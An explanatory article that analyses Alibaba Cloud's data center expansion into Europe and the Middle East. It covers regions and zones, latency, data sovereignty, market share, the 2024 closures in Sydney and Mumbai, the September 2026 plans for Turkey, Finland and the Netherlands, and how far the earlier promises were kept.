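# Alibaba Cloud's data center expansion in Europe and the Middle East

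## What a cloud region is and what Alibaba Cloud sells

Alibaba Cloud is the cloud computing business of Alibaba Group, the Chinese company behind the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. On 23 September 2026, at its annual Apsara Conference in Hangzhou, Alibaba Cloud (2026) announced that it would open its first cloud regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands within 12 months and expand several existing sites in Europe, the Gulf and Asia. It said its network then had 107 availability zones in 31 regions.

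### Data centers, zones and regions

Cloud customers rent computing power over the internet instead of owning the machines. The machines are in data centers, buildings that house servers and their power supply, cooling and network links. An availability zone is one or more data centers with separate power and network, so that a fault in one zone does not stop the others. A cloud region is a geographic area where a provider runs one or more of these zones and where customers can choose to keep their data. Alibaba Cloud usually names a region after its city, according to its *Regions and zones* (2025), so a customer who picks "Malaysia (Kuala Lumpur)" gets machines in Kuala Lumpur.

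Regions differ a lot in size. The September figures average about 3.5 zones per region, but Alibaba Cloud counts 12 in Beijing. The word "region" therefore doesn't indicate how many servers a site holds or how much power it draws. Some products are also unavailable in some regions, according to Alibaba Cloud's companion guide to its zones.

Two zones can share a building. VMware, which makes software for running data centers, accepts zones in separate data centers within one metropolitan area, or in separate halls of one large data center if each hall is its own fire compartment. Alibaba Cloud defines a zone as an isolated location with its own power and network, which allows both arrangements.

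A provider can also open a region without building a data center. Under colocation, it rents space and power in another company's data center, brings in its own servers and runs them under its own name. In a similar arrangement in Saudi Arabia, BytePlus, the business cloud arm of TikTok's owner ByteDance, agreed in September 2026 to set up its first Middle Eastern region on the telecom operator Mobily's existing data center infrastructure, according to *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

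Customers may never notice whether Alibaba Cloud builds a data center or rents space in one, but the choice matters to the host country because a rented hall brings little construction work and the tenant can leave when the lease ends. Alibaba Cloud's promise to "establish" new regions could mean either. The 12-month deadline is weak evidence that at least some of the new sites will use rented or already finished space, since a large data center usually takes longer than that to go from bare ground to first servers.

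### Distance and delay

Light in glass fiber covers about 200,000 km a second, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Istanbul lies about 1,860 km from Frankfurt, the home of Alibaba Cloud's German region. A request from one city and the reply from the other therefore need at least

2 × 1,860 km ÷ 200,000 km/s = 0.0186 seconds,

or about 19 milliseconds. Real connections are slower, because cables do not run in straight lines and every router on the way adds a little. For a server in Istanbul itself, at the end of 50 km of fiber, the same sum gives half a millisecond.

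Nobody reading a web page would notice a single 19-millisecond delay, but software often incurs that delay many times. Opening a new encrypted connection and fetching the first reply typically takes three round trips, or 56 milliseconds. If a shop's software runs in Istanbul and has to query a database in Frankfurt 50 times in a row to build one page, the page takes nearly a second longer. The usual solution is to keep the software and the database in the same place. Alibaba Cloud advises customers to choose a region by both delay and price, since the same server can cost more in one region than in another.

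How much this delay matters depends on the use. In automated trading, the fastest program gets the price, so a program in Frankfurt will lose on an Istanbul exchange to any rival with a server next door. A fast online game redraws the picture 60 times a second, once every 17 milliseconds, so a player in Istanbul on a Frankfurt server sees the result of each move at least one frame late. Voice calls can tolerate more delay, because callers start talking over each other only when the total reaches a few hundred milliseconds. But compression and buffering account for part of that total, and a voice assistant also has to fit the AI model's processing time into it.

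The delay matters little for long AI answers. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds, and the round trip to Frankfurt adds 0.2% to that. The delay occurs only once because the tokens travel in a stream. A round trip between Frankfurt and Beijing, about 7,800 km apart, would add only 78 milliseconds, less than 1%.

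So speed is a poor reason to put AI chips in Europe, especially in a Dutch region. Amsterdam is about 365 km from Frankfurt, and the round trip takes less than 4 milliseconds. The case is stronger for Helsinki, which is about 1,500 km from Frankfurt with a round trip of 15 milliseconds, and strongest for Istanbul.

### Backup and legal duties

The risk of failure gives a customer a stronger reason to care about location. Alibaba Cloud recommends spreading servers over several zones for disaster recovery, and keeping them in one zone where low delay matters more. Suppose each of two zones is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down at once for a millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year.

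Two zones in one city may share an electricity grid or a flood plain, and one bad software update from the provider can hit both at once. Cautious customers therefore keep another copy in a second region, but the distance adds delay. A bank's database may wait until the backup copy is safe before confirming a payment, which adds a round trip to every payment. That round trip takes half a millisecond between zones 50 km apart, but 19 milliseconds between Istanbul and Frankfurt. Many companies let the distant copy lag slightly behind instead, and accept that they could lose the last few seconds of data in a disaster.

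Some companies are required by a statute, a regulator or a contract to keep certain data in a given country, which can rule out a distant backup. A Turkish company with such a requirement could not back up that data in Frankfurt, so its options would depend on how many zones the provider runs in Turkey. A German company that only has to keep its data within the EU could pair Frankfurt with a site in France or the Netherlands.

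Keeping data stored and processed in a given country or area is called data residency. Data sovereignty is the question of whose laws and whose staff can reach the data, wherever it is stored. Imagine a Finnish clinic that keeps its patient records in a future Alibaba Cloud region in Finland. The records never leave the country, so the clinic has residency. But a company with its headquarters in Hangzhou runs the machines, its engineers maintain the software, and Chinese authorities can address demands to it under Chinese law. Encryption helps only in part. If the clinic alone holds the key, the stored records are safe from the provider, but a server normally has to decrypt data to work on it. (The same clinic would face the same question with an American provider, with American law in place of Chinese.)

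Many buyers now pay specifically for sovereignty. The market research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in February that spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure would reach $80 billion in 2026, up 35.6% in a year, with governments as the main buyers. It attributed the growth to organizations outside the United States and China that want more technological independence. A local Alibaba region offers these buyers data residency, but they also want sovereignty, which is harder to provide.

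According to CBINEWS's *Gartner发布2026云AI基础设施魔力象限* (2026), Gartner placed Alibaba Cloud among six leaders in its first review of cloud infrastructure for AI, but cautioned that customers in some regulated industries may face legal barriers if they store data on a platform that a Chinese company owns and runs. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst whom Global Times interviewed, thinks European demand centers on compliance and sovereign AI, and expects large AI projects to matter more in the Middle East.

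### Alibaba Cloud's business

Alibaba Group reorganized its businesses in the spring of 2026, and its results for the June quarter divide them into four segments (Alibaba Group, 2026). AI Cloud and Compute Services combines the cloud business with T-Head, the group's chip designer. AI Labs and Applications contains the laboratories that build the group's AI models, along with the consumer app and the office assistant that run on those models. The third segment is e-commerce, and the fourth contains the remaining businesses.

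E-commerce still earns most of Alibaba's profit. In that quarter the segment had adjusted earnings before interest, tax and amortization of 39.7 billion yuan ($5.9 billion). The cloud segment earned 5.6 billion yuan, and the AI laboratories and apps lost 13.9 billion yuan.

But the cloud business is growing much faster than the shops. Its revenue rose 53% to 60.97 billion yuan in the September quarter, when the whole group took in 271.52 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Part of the cloud revenue comes from other Alibaba businesses, which rent its servers. Revenue from outside customers grew faster, by 64%, according to Alibaba Group's (2026) results for the quarter.

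What do these customers buy? In its annual report of May 2026, Alibaba Group (2026) divides the cloud offering into three tiers:

- Infrastructure as a service is the renting of servers, storage and networks by use. The customer installs and runs its own software on them.
- Platform as a service adds ready-made tools, such as a database that the provider keeps running and up to date.
- Model as a service is paid access to an AI model that the provider runs. The customer sends text or images and pays by use, usually by the token, without ever dealing with a server.

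AI-related products have so far been the smaller part of this business, bringing in 12.4 billion yuan in the June quarter, about a quarter of the cloud segment's revenue. AI's share of the wider market is smaller still. Gartner (2026) estimated in August that customers worldwide spent $222 billion on infrastructure as a service in 2025, including $21.5 billion on infrastructure built for AI. It expects AI infrastructure to account for $66 billion of $360 billion in 2027, which is less than a fifth. If customers in Alibaba's new regions resemble cloud customers elsewhere, much of their use will be for websites, databases and company software, although Alibaba presents the regions as AI infrastructure.

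Alibaba's Qwen family includes AI models for text, images and other media, and anyone can download and run many of them for free. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Alibaba launches international data center push*, Qwen is among the most downloaded AI models in the world. In August 2026, Alibaba released the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its flagship Qwen3.8-Max.

This openness also lets a European company that likes Qwen but distrusts a Chinese host run the model on its own machines or on machines rented from a European provider, and Alibaba Cloud then earns nothing from the computing. But a model's size can make this impractical. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, which fill 2.4 terabytes of memory at one byte each, while a server with eight 192-gigabyte AI chips has about 1.5 terabytes. Few companies will want to buy and maintain several such servers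 for one model, and those that don't are the likely customers for model as a service.

Demand for that service has risen quickly. Alibaba Cloud sells model access through its Model Studio platform. The research firm Omdia reported that average daily token use of the platform's public models grew sixfold in three months, according to Business Wire. In September the company added Smart Studio, which lets other businesses sell access to models under their own brand and at their own prices. A wary customer could then buy from a local telecom operator, for example, although this would not by itself change who runs the machines.

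Alibaba Group says its target customers outside China are international companies and Chinese companies expanding abroad. Chen told Global Times that Chinese cloud providers used to serve mainly the Chinese companies and now compete for local ones as well. A Chinese online retailer that moves into the Netherlands may already use Alibaba Cloud at home and have little reason to switch, but Alibaba would have to win a Dutch insurer from an American or European rival.

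### Its rank in the market

Gartner ranked Alibaba fourth in the world by revenue from infrastructure as a service in 2025, and first in Asia-Pacific with 22.5% of the market, up from 20.8% a year earlier, TechNode Global reported. Its worldwide share was 7.7%, according to ZDNet Korea's *알리바바클라우드, AI 수요 타고 아태 IaaS 선두 굳혔다*. That share is worth roughly $17 billion, based on Gartner's estimate of the total market.

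Alibaba ranked fourth in 2024, far behind Amazon and Microsoft. Gartner (2025) put Amazon's share of the market at 37.7%, Microsoft's at 23.9%, Google's at 9.0%, Alibaba's at 7.2% and Huawei's at 4.1%. Alibaba's share had fallen from 7.9% in 2023 because its revenue grew by 11.8% while the market grew by 22.5%. Its share rose to 7.7% in 2025, which Alibaba Cloud presented as a success of its AI strategy. That rise recovered a little over two thirds of the share it had lost in 2024.

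Another research firm, Synergy, ranks Alibaba lower, placing it fifth in the third quarter of 2026 with 4% of the market, just behind Oracle and far behind Amazon (26%), Microsoft (19%) and Google (16%), as reported by Haranas (2026) in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Unlike the other firm, Synergy also counts platform services and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer, according to TechTarget's *GenAI drives $119B cloud revenue in Q4*. By Synergy's count, Alibaba's share has stayed near 4% for several years. The whole market grew by 55% in the year to that quarter, so a company had to grow about as fast to keep its share.

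Alibaba Cloud's lead in Asia-Pacific also needs qualifying, because Gartner includes China in the region. The company is first in mainland China and Hong Kong, second in Malaysia and Indonesia, and third in Singapore. These are the individual markets it named when it publicized the 2025 ranking, and none of them is in Europe or the Middle East.

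## Earlier sites and plans, 2016 to August 2026

Alibaba Cloud has been in Europe and the Middle East for ten years. On 21 November 2016 it announced four new data centers, in Dubai, Frankfurt, Sydney and Japan, all to open by the end of that year. The Dubai center began initial operations on the day of the announcement, according to Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud Expands Global Offering with Four New Data Centers* (2016).

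Alibaba Cloud was a small business in 2016. *Alibaba Cloud Expands Global Footprint With Four New Data Centers*, an article on Alibaba's news site Alizila, put its revenue for the quarter to September 2016 at 1.49 billion yuan ($224 million), roughly a fortieth of the figure for the same quarter of 2026. It had 2.3 million customers, of whom 651,000 paid. Fortune (2016) reported that the four openings gave it eight facilities abroad and six in China, but most of its data remained in China.

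### Entry through partners

In Dubai, the company worked through YVOLV, a joint venture with the Dubai holding company Meraas. YVOLV was to build applications and data tools on Alibaba's technology to support the emirate's "smart city" plans. In Frankfurt, Alibaba Cloud had no joint venture and colocated its servers in data centers owned by the telecom operator Vodafone Germany. For Japan, it had SB Cloud, a joint venture with SoftBank, and hoped to sell to SoftBank's existing business customers. Alibaba Group named no such partner for Sydney.

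Yu Sicheng, who ran the international cloud business, told Alizila that Alibaba looked for strong local partners because they reduced the risk of investing capital and knew the market better than Alibaba did.

An example with invented numbers shows how renting reduces the risk. Suppose a hall costs $20 million to build and $2 million a year to run, while renting the same space costs $5 million a year, including running costs. Owning saves $3 million a year, so the building takes nearly seven years to pay for itself. A company that leaves after three years has spent $15 million if it rented, or $26 million if it built, in which case it also has a building to sell.

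The tenant still has to buy the servers. At an AI site, the chips can cost more than the building, so the landlord takes on a smaller share of the risk than at an ordinary data center.

Renting costs more in the long run, and a tenant can expand only into space the landlord has free. A joint venture partner shares the losses, but also the profits and the decisions. Some partners are competitors too, since telecom operators often sell their own cloud services.

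Renting space from a local company does little for data sovereignty, since the servers and software in Frankfurt were still Alibaba's. A partner that runs the machines with its own staff would do more. Alibaba Cloud may have such an arrangement in Saudi Arabia, where it lists a "Partner Region" in Riyadh with two zones, but the label doesn't show who operates them.

Opening in Dubai was a bolder move than opening in Frankfurt, where Amazon had been running a region since 2014. Alibaba Group said it would be the first major global provider to offer public cloud services from a data center in the Middle East, and Microsoft and Amazon did not open regions there until 2019. Alibaba Cloud does not seem to have done much with its lead in the Gulf, since it took nearly nine years to open a second data center in Dubai.

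### London and a larger Frankfurt

The London region opened on 22 October 2018 with two zones, which brought the network to 52 zones in 19 regions, according to Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud Expands European Presence with UK Data Centres* (2018). Data Center Dynamics reported that each zone has its own data center, so customers could spread their servers over two buildings from the first day. Yeming Wang, who ran Alibaba Cloud in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told the outlet that the UK was the largest public cloud market in Europe.

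Alibaba Group did not name a landlord in London. TechRadar's *Alibaba Cloud expands to UK* mentioned but did not confirm rumors of talks with the telecom operator BT about an arrangement like the one with Vodafone.

Much of the early case for choosing Alibaba in Europe was about China. Yu told Reuters in 2016 that the company could offer the United States and Europe "plus China, which is quite difficult". The only customer Alibaba Group quoted at the London launch, the information company Ascential, praised its support "especially in a complex market such as China". This is a good argument for a multinational with Chinese operations, but it is irrelevant to a company that sells only in Britain.

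Alibaba Cloud also expanded in Frankfurt, opening its third data center there in 2022, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Cloud Cuts Prices for Specific Overseas Markets in Global Expansion Drive*. When the company later cut the price of rented servers in selected markets abroad, Frankfurt got the largest discounts. An industry insider interviewed by Yicai saw the cuts as a sign that the company was determined to expand market by market. They could equally mean that it had idle servers in Frankfurt. Alibaba Cloud does not publish how heavily customers use each region, so the price alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

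### The closures in Sydney and Mumbai

Alibaba Cloud has also left India and Australia. In late June 2024 it announced that it would shut its Mumbai region on 15 July and its Sydney region on 30 September. Each had two zones, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Alibaba to exit data centers in Australia and India* (2024). Mumbai had opened in 2018. Sydney, one of the four sites of 2016, lasted less than eight years.

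Alibaba Cloud gave a commercial reason in *End of service for KMS in the Australia (Sydney) and India (Mumbai)* (2024), a notice to users of one of its security products. It said it had reviewed its infrastructure investments and would spend more in markets such as Southeast Asia and Mexico.

Some of the trade press suspected political reasons for the closures in Australia and India. The Australian Property Journal wrote that Alibaba was anticipating possible changes to Australian data sovereignty policy. Caillavet (2024), in *Alibaba Shutting Down Data Centres in Australia, India as Sovereignty Issue Sharpens*, made the same connection. But the Alibaba statement that the Journal quoted contains nothing about sovereignty. India had banned dozens of Chinese apps in 2020, including Alibaba's UC Browser, which is unlikely to have helped Alibaba sell cloud services there.

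Alibaba then spent the money where it had said it would, opening a region in Mexico in early 2025 and a second one in Malaysia in 2026. That makes the stated reason believable but doesn't rule out the other one, since a company may prefer Mexico partly because it expects trouble in Australia.

The closure notice gives some idea of what a similar closure would mean for a customer in Europe. It concerned the Key Management Service, which holds the keys customers use to encrypt their data. The company warned that customers who had not finished moving by the deadline might be unable to decrypt their data. It recommended moving to Singapore, which is about 6,300 km from Sydney, so every round trip between the two would take at least 63 milliseconds. Customers required to keep their data in Australia could not follow this advice and had to find another provider.

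The public announcement came less than three weeks before the Mumbai shutdown, although the company said it had already notified customers. It had earlier indicated that its Australian operations would not be affected, according to TechRadar's *Alibaba Cloud closes some key data centers*. Frankfurt, London and Dubai have stayed open, but a cautious European buyer might still ask for a minimum service period in the contract and keep a tested copy of its data elsewhere.

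### The plan of September 2025

On 24 September 2025, fifteen months after announcing the closures, the company presented new expansion plans at its Apsara Conference. Alibaba Cloud (2025) said it would "launch its first data centers in Brazil, France, and the Netherlands" and add data centers in Mexico, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and Dubai "in the coming year". It also promised service centers in Indonesia and Germany for round-the-clock customer support in several languages.

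The data center plans were all in one sentence, with the deadline at the end, after Dubai. The deadline may apply to all eight places or only the last five. Verdict (2025) split the sentence in two and attached the deadline only to the five. RCR Wireless' *Alibaba Cloud announces international expansion* (2025) also put "over the coming year" with that group. This reading is more natural because the words directly follow the list of additional sites, but it is also reasonable to read the whole sentence as a one-year plan.

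The choice between the narrow and wide readings matters only for the Netherlands, because Alibaba Cloud opened sites in the other seven places by the end of August 2026. The Dutch region opened on 29 October 2026, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Alibaba Cloud launches first Dutch region with two data centres* (2026). That was five weeks late on the wide reading, but Alibaba Cloud met its deadline everywhere on the narrow one.

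The September plan was also easy to fulfill because Alibaba Cloud didn't specify the number of buildings, floor space or electric power for any of the eight places, so a single rented hall would have been enough in most of them. Parts of the plan were not new. Data Center Dynamics had reported in 2024 that Alibaba planned a Mexican region and, within three years, more data centers in Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and South Korea. Alibaba Cloud (2025) had announced a second South Korean data center for the end of June 2025, three months before the conference, so only a third data center there could count toward the September plan.

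### What opened

Dubai came first. In October 2025, Alibaba Cloud launched its second data center in the city at GITEX Global, a technology fair, as part of a three-year investment plan of 380 billion yuan ($53 billion), according to Dubai Media Office's *Alibaba Cloud Launches Second Data Center in Dubai* (2025). Fitting out a data center takes more than a few weeks, so the site must have been nearly ready when the company promised it in September.

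Outside China, the company seems to have one zone per data center, with five of each in Malaysia and five of each in Tokyo. If this holds for Dubai, the city had a single zone for almost nine years, and customers who wanted a second copy of their data had to keep it in another region until the second site opened. A round trip to Frankfurt, about 4,800 km away, takes at least 48 milliseconds, compared with a millisecond or less between two zones in Dubai.

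Alibaba Cloud named five companies at the launch, with rather different commitments:

- Wio Bank, a digital bank in the United Arab Emirates, signed a memorandum of understanding to develop AI banking agents that would run in the Dubai data centers. It uses several cloud providers, and Alibaba would be one of them.
- BYOND Asia, which makes talking digital characters, signed a similar memorandum and plans to move its service to Alibaba Cloud.
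- ACCUMED, which handles billing for hospitals and clinics, had already moved core systems.
- The Game Company chose Alibaba Cloud for its game streaming service.
- Atos, the French IT services group, became a reseller in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific.

ACCUMED is the strongest evidence of demand among the five, because a memorandum of understanding normally does not commit anyone to buy anything. The announcement did not mention YVOLV or Meraas, and named a different local partner, OneCloud, for the work with ACCUMED. There is no public information on whether the 2016 joint venture had any part in the second site.

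The next openings were in Asia. Alibaba Cloud announced its fourth Japanese data center on 11 March (Alibaba Cloud, 2026) and its fifth on 18 June (Alibaba Cloud, 2026), both in Tokyo. It also opened a second Malaysian region in Johor, across the strait from Singapore. Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026) attributes the choice of Johor to demand spilling over from Singapore. Alibaba Cloud also opened a new zone in Mexico, which it mentioned in a summary of its June openings without giving a date.

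Alibaba Cloud opened two availability zones in Paris on 17 June 2026, calling them its third European hub, after Germany and the UK (Alibaba Cloud, 2026). They were its first new European region since 2018, according to The Stack's *Alibaba opens French cloud AZs after landing UEFA Qwen deal*.

The Paris region opened with ordinary cloud products: servers, storage, networks, databases, security and developer tools. In the release, which Vietnam Investment Review (2026) carried in full, Alibaba Cloud said its services for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) would follow in the second half of the year. The company did not mention Model Studio, which it made available in Japan a day later. In its first months, the Paris region therefore probably offered AI developers less than Tokyo did, even though Alibaba Cloud described itself in the release as a provider of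 AI infrastructure.

Alibaba also did not name a French company that would use the region. It cited demand from retail, software, creative AI platforms and sports technology, and gave three existing partners as examples. One was the German software maker SAP, but that cooperation starts in China and is meant to expand later to Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Another was the 2024 Paris Olympics, where Alibaba's cloud carried live broadcast signals. The third was UEFA, the European football association, which had signed a multi-year contract in May 2026. These are large and demanding users, but two of the three are sports bodies that have made Alibaba an official partner, and such a contract is little evidence of whether a French retailer would move its database.

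Feifei Li, the chief technology officer and head of international business, described the Paris offer as "sovereign, secure, and intelligent". In the release, the company said the site follows European rules on privacy, cybersecurity and sovereignty. It did not explain how a region run by a Chinese company could offer sovereignty as well as data residency. It also left out the site's cost, its power supply and who owns the buildings.

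The last additions, in August, were in South Korea and Brazil. The third South Korean data center opened on 18 August, according to W.Media's *Alibaba Cloud expands South Korean footprint with third data center* (2026). Ten days later, W.Media's *Alibaba Cloud’s first South American region goes online in Brazil* (2026) reported that the Brazilian region had opened. It has two data centers, according to Fierce Network's *Alibaba Cloud launches first cloud region in Brazil*. NeoFeed, a Brazilian business outlet, had reported São Paulo as the location of the first.

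| Promise of September 2025 | What opened | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More in Dubai | Second data center | October 2025 | Dubai Media Office |
| More in Japan | Fourth data center, Tokyo | 11 March 2026 | Alibaba Cloud |
| More in Japan | Fifth data center, Tokyo | 18 June 2026 | Alibaba Cloud |
| More in Malaysia | Johor region, two data centers | By 9 June 2026 | Computer Weekly |
| More in Mexico | Second zone | By June 2026 | Alibaba Cloud |
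| First in France | Paris region, two zones | 17 June 2026 | Alibaba Cloud |
| More in South Korea | Third data center, Seoul | 18 August 2026 | W.Media |
| First in Brazil | Brazilian region, two data centers | Late August 2026 | W.Media |
| First in the Netherlands | Still unopened in August 2026 | – | Vietnam Investment Review |

Nearly all of these dates come from the company's own announcements, which the trade press repeated. A false claim that a site had opened would be hard to keep up for long, because customers can try to rent a server there. But nobody outside the company seems to have measured how large any of the sites are.

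### Counting zones and regions

With each opening Alibaba Cloud publishes a new total for its network. The totals do not rise steadily.

| Date | Zones | Regions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 52 | 19 | Alibaba Group |
| Mid-2024 | 89 | 30 | Data Center Dynamics |
| 24 September 2025 | 91 | 29 | Alibaba Cloud |
| 17 June 2026 | 105 | 32 | Vietnam Investment Review |
| 28 August 2026 | 106 | 31 | W.Media |
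| 23 September 2026 | 107 | 31 | Alibaba Cloud |

Alibaba Cloud closed its Sydney and Mumbai regions in 2024 and opened one in Mexico in early 2025, which accounts for the first drop in regions, from 30 to 29.

The second came in the summer of 2026, while the company was announcing nothing but openings. By 18 August, with Seoul's third data center running, it had 104 zones in 30 regions, according to SAPinsider (2026). That was one zone and two regions fewer than in June. Alibaba Cloud does not appear to have given a reason for the drop, but its list of regions makes it fairly clear which ones went. The entries on the list add up to 105 zones in 32 regions, the same as the June total, and two of them, Nanjing and Fuzhou in eastern China, have the label "Closing Down". Each had one zone. Without them, and with the new one in Seoul, the sums are

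105 − 2 + 1 = 104 zones and 32 − 2 = 30 regions,

which are exactly the August figures. The Brazilian region then added two zones and one region.

An older version of the list already has the same label on both sites, so the closures were not a sudden decision. That version must date from before March 2026 because it includes only three zones in Tokyo. Why the company gave up the two sites is less clear. It calls them "local regions", but Wuhan is also a local region with a single zone and does not have the label. The reason, whatever it was, concerned China, and no region in Europe or the Middle East disappeared.

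The older list has 92 zones, one more than the September 2025 total. The second Dubai data center would account for the difference. If so, the two lists show that the company added 17 zones from September 2025 to the end of August 2026. Eleven were in the September 2025 plan: two each in Tokyo, Johor, Paris and Brazil, and one each in Dubai, Mexico and Seoul. Five more were in mainland China, and Singapore got one that was not in the plan. Subtracting Nanjing and Fuzhou gives 91 + 17 − 2 = 106, the August total. The September 2026 total of 107 implies one more zone in an existing region.

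Alibaba Cloud added a net 39 zones in the seven years from October 2018 to September 2025, or between five and six a year, and then 16 in the following twelve months. Of the 17 zones accounted for in the lists, only three were in Europe or the Middle East, two in Paris and one in Dubai.

After the Paris opening, Europe and the Middle East together had 11 zones: three in Frankfurt and two each in London, Paris, Dubai and Riyadh. Beijing alone had 12. Alibaba Cloud's total of 105 leaves out 20 separate zones for financial companies and five for government bodies, all in China. A European bank or ministry that rents from Alibaba Cloud in Europe must therefore use the same public zones as every other customer.

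## The September 2026 announcement, country by country

On 23 September 2026 in Hangzhou, Feifei Li presented the next round of expansion, less than a month after the Brazilian region opened. Alibaba Cloud (2026) promised that over the following 12 months it would "establish its first cloud regions" in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands, and expand its "data center footprint" in Germany, France, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong.

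The first promise is easy to check against the company's list of regions. The second is much vaguer. Alibaba Cloud could fulfill it by opening a new zone in Frankfurt, or by adding a few rows of servers to a hall it already uses, which outsiders could not see.

Four of the eight places (the Netherlands, France, Malaysia and Dubai) had already been in the September 2025 plan. The Netherlands was the only one of the four where nothing had opened since. Announcing the Dutch region again gave the company up to another year to deliver it.

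| Country | Promise of September 2026 | Zones in June 2026 | In the 2025 plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | First region | 0 | No |
| Finland | First region | 0 | No |
| Netherlands | First region | 0 | Yes |
| Germany | Expansion | 3 | Only a service center |
| France | Expansion | 2 | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Expansion | 2 | Yes |

According to ServerNews' *Alibaba Cloud расширяет присутствие в Европе* (2026), an Alibaba representative gave the technology site eWeek a rough order for the new regions, with the Netherlands opening in October and Finland and Turkey the next year. Given the 12-month limit, the Finnish and Turkish regions would open between January and late September 2027.

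### What Alibaba Cloud did not disclose

The company did not name a city for any of the new regions. It gave no figures for electric power, spending or the number of zones. It also did not say who owns the buildings, which types of chip they will use or which AI services will be available at launch.

Several journalists noticed that the announcement lacked details. Oral (2026), in *Alibaba Türkiye’de ilk bulut bölgesini kuruyor* in the Turkish business daily Dünya, pointed out that the city, opening date, investment, power and number of data centers and zones in Turkey were unknown. FrenchWeb's *ALIBABA étend son cloud en Europe* found no details of the extra capacity in France or the services that would run on it. The company also has not said how much of its worldwide target of 20 gigawatts is meant for Europe.

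Customers would want to know which chips each site uses and who owns the building, as well as the number of zones. The chips affect which AI models a site can run and at what price, and the owner controls who can enter the building.

Li's one stated reason for the expansion was to bring computing closer to customers and partners. But all six customer projects described in the release concern Asia: Panasonic's digital business in Shanghai, Unity China, an Indonesian parcel company, a Malaysian entertainment group and two software companies expanding in Asian markets. The company launched three AI products the same day but did not say whether any would be available in the new regions.

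Outsiders have suggested other motives. Chen Jing, the analyst interviewed by Global Times, thinks Chinese providers are also going abroad to secure computing and power, though Alibaba Cloud has not said this. The Business Times' *Alibaba to add data centres in Europe, Middle East amid AI push* discussed the plan in the context of the rivalry between Beijing and Washington, with Washington wanting other countries to prefer American technology. The announcement came just before Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, but the timing is weak evidence of a political purpose, since Alibaba Cloud also announced new sites at its September conference the year before.

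### Turkey

The legal reason for a local region is clearest in Turkey, where some data has to stay in the country. Since 2020, the banking regulator has required banks to keep their primary and backup systems there. Payment companies have a similar duty, and PayPal stopped serving Turkish customers in 2016 after the regulator refused it a license. Under a 2019 presidential circular, public bodies may use cloud storage for their data only on their own systems or with a domestic provider under their control.

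An Alibaba region in Turkey would not automatically meet these rules. A bank may put its main systems in a cloud if the provider reserves the hardware for that bank alone or, with the regulator's permission, for that bank and other supervised financial companies. An ordinary public zone meets neither condition. Alibaba Cloud runs separate zones for financial companies in China but has not announced one for Turkey. Ministries seem even harder to win as customers, given the preference for domestic providers.

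Most other companies have more freedom. Turkish data protection law lets them send personal data abroad under certain conditions, such as signing a standard contract and notifying the authority. A game studio in Istanbul can therefore already rent servers in Frankfurt. A local region would save it some paperwork and the 19-millisecond round trip.

Alibaba also has a large potential customer in the country, the online retailer Trendyol. It owns 86.5% of Trendyol, according to NTV's *Çinli Alibaba Türkiye'ye “bulut” getirecek* (2026). Trendyol could use part of a new region's capacity from the first day, which would make the investment less risky, but this is an inference because Alibaba Cloud did not mention Trendyol in the announcement. If Trendyol becomes the main user, heavy use of the Turkish region would be weak evidence of demand from other companies. Revenue from outside customers would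 be a better measure, but the company does not publish that figure by country.

In January 2023, the newspaper Sabah quoted Alibaba's president, Michael Evans, on plans to invest more than $1 billion in Turkey, including in a data center near Ankara and a logistics center at Istanbul's airport. Alibaba Cloud did not mention those plans in September 2026, so it is unclear whether the new Turkish region is the same project.

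Istanbul has more customers than Ankara, but it lies close to a major earthquake fault, so two zones there could fail together. A magnitude 6.2 earthquake shook the city in April 2025. Splitting the sites between Istanbul and Ankara, about 350 km apart, would be much safer, but each round trip between them would take at least 3.5 milliseconds.

Alibaba Cloud will also have competition in Turkey. Huawei already runs a cloud region in Istanbul, and Google and the telecom operator Turkcell announced in November 2025 that they would open one in the country. If Alibaba's region opens in 2027, it could still open before Google's.

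### Finland

Finland has 5.6 million people, so local demand alone is a weak reason to build there. Cheap electricity and cold air are stronger reasons, although Alibaba Cloud has not cited either.

The average wholesale price of electricity in 2024 was about €46 per megawatt-hour in Finland and €79 in Germany. Large Finnish data centers also paid a reduced electricity tax of only €0.50 per megawatt-hour. In its plans for the 2026 budget, the government decided to end this discount from July 2026 and charge data centers the general rate of €22.40. For a site that draws 10 megawatts all year, the change would cost

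10 MW × 8,760 hours × €21.90 = about €1.9 million a year.

Finland would still be cheaper than Germany, where the standard electricity tax is €20.50 per megawatt-hour. At 2024 prices, excluding grid fees, Finland's advantage would shrink from €53 to €31 per megawatt-hour, or from €4.6 million to €2.7 million a year for the same site.

A saving of €2.7 million is welcome but small compared with the cost of AI servers. Suppose the site holds 800 of them, each drawing 10 kilowatts and costing €250,000, with the remaining 2 megawatts going to cooling and losses. The servers cost €200 million, or €40 million a year if they last five years. An ordinary cloud site has cheaper servers that stay in use longer, so electricity makes up more of its total cost and the tax change hurts it more than an AI site of the same power.

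Helsinki's average annual temperature is only 6 or 7 °C, so a data center there can use outside air or cold water for cooling most of the year instead of running chillers. If a connection is close enough, it can also sell its waste heat to the district heating networks that pipe hot water to homes in Finnish cities.

Finland would suit work where a few milliseconds of delay don't matter, such as training models or processing large batches of documents for customers elsewhere in Europe. That work needs good cables to the continent, such as C-Lion1, which runs along the Baltic seabed from Helsinki to Rostock in Germany. C-Lion1 broke in November 2024, and investigators suspected that the anchor of a Chinese ship, the Yi Peng 3, had damaged it. Traffic continued through Sweden, so a single break does not cut Finland off. Still, a customer who uses Finland as a backup site would want to know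 which routes Alibaba Cloud rents.

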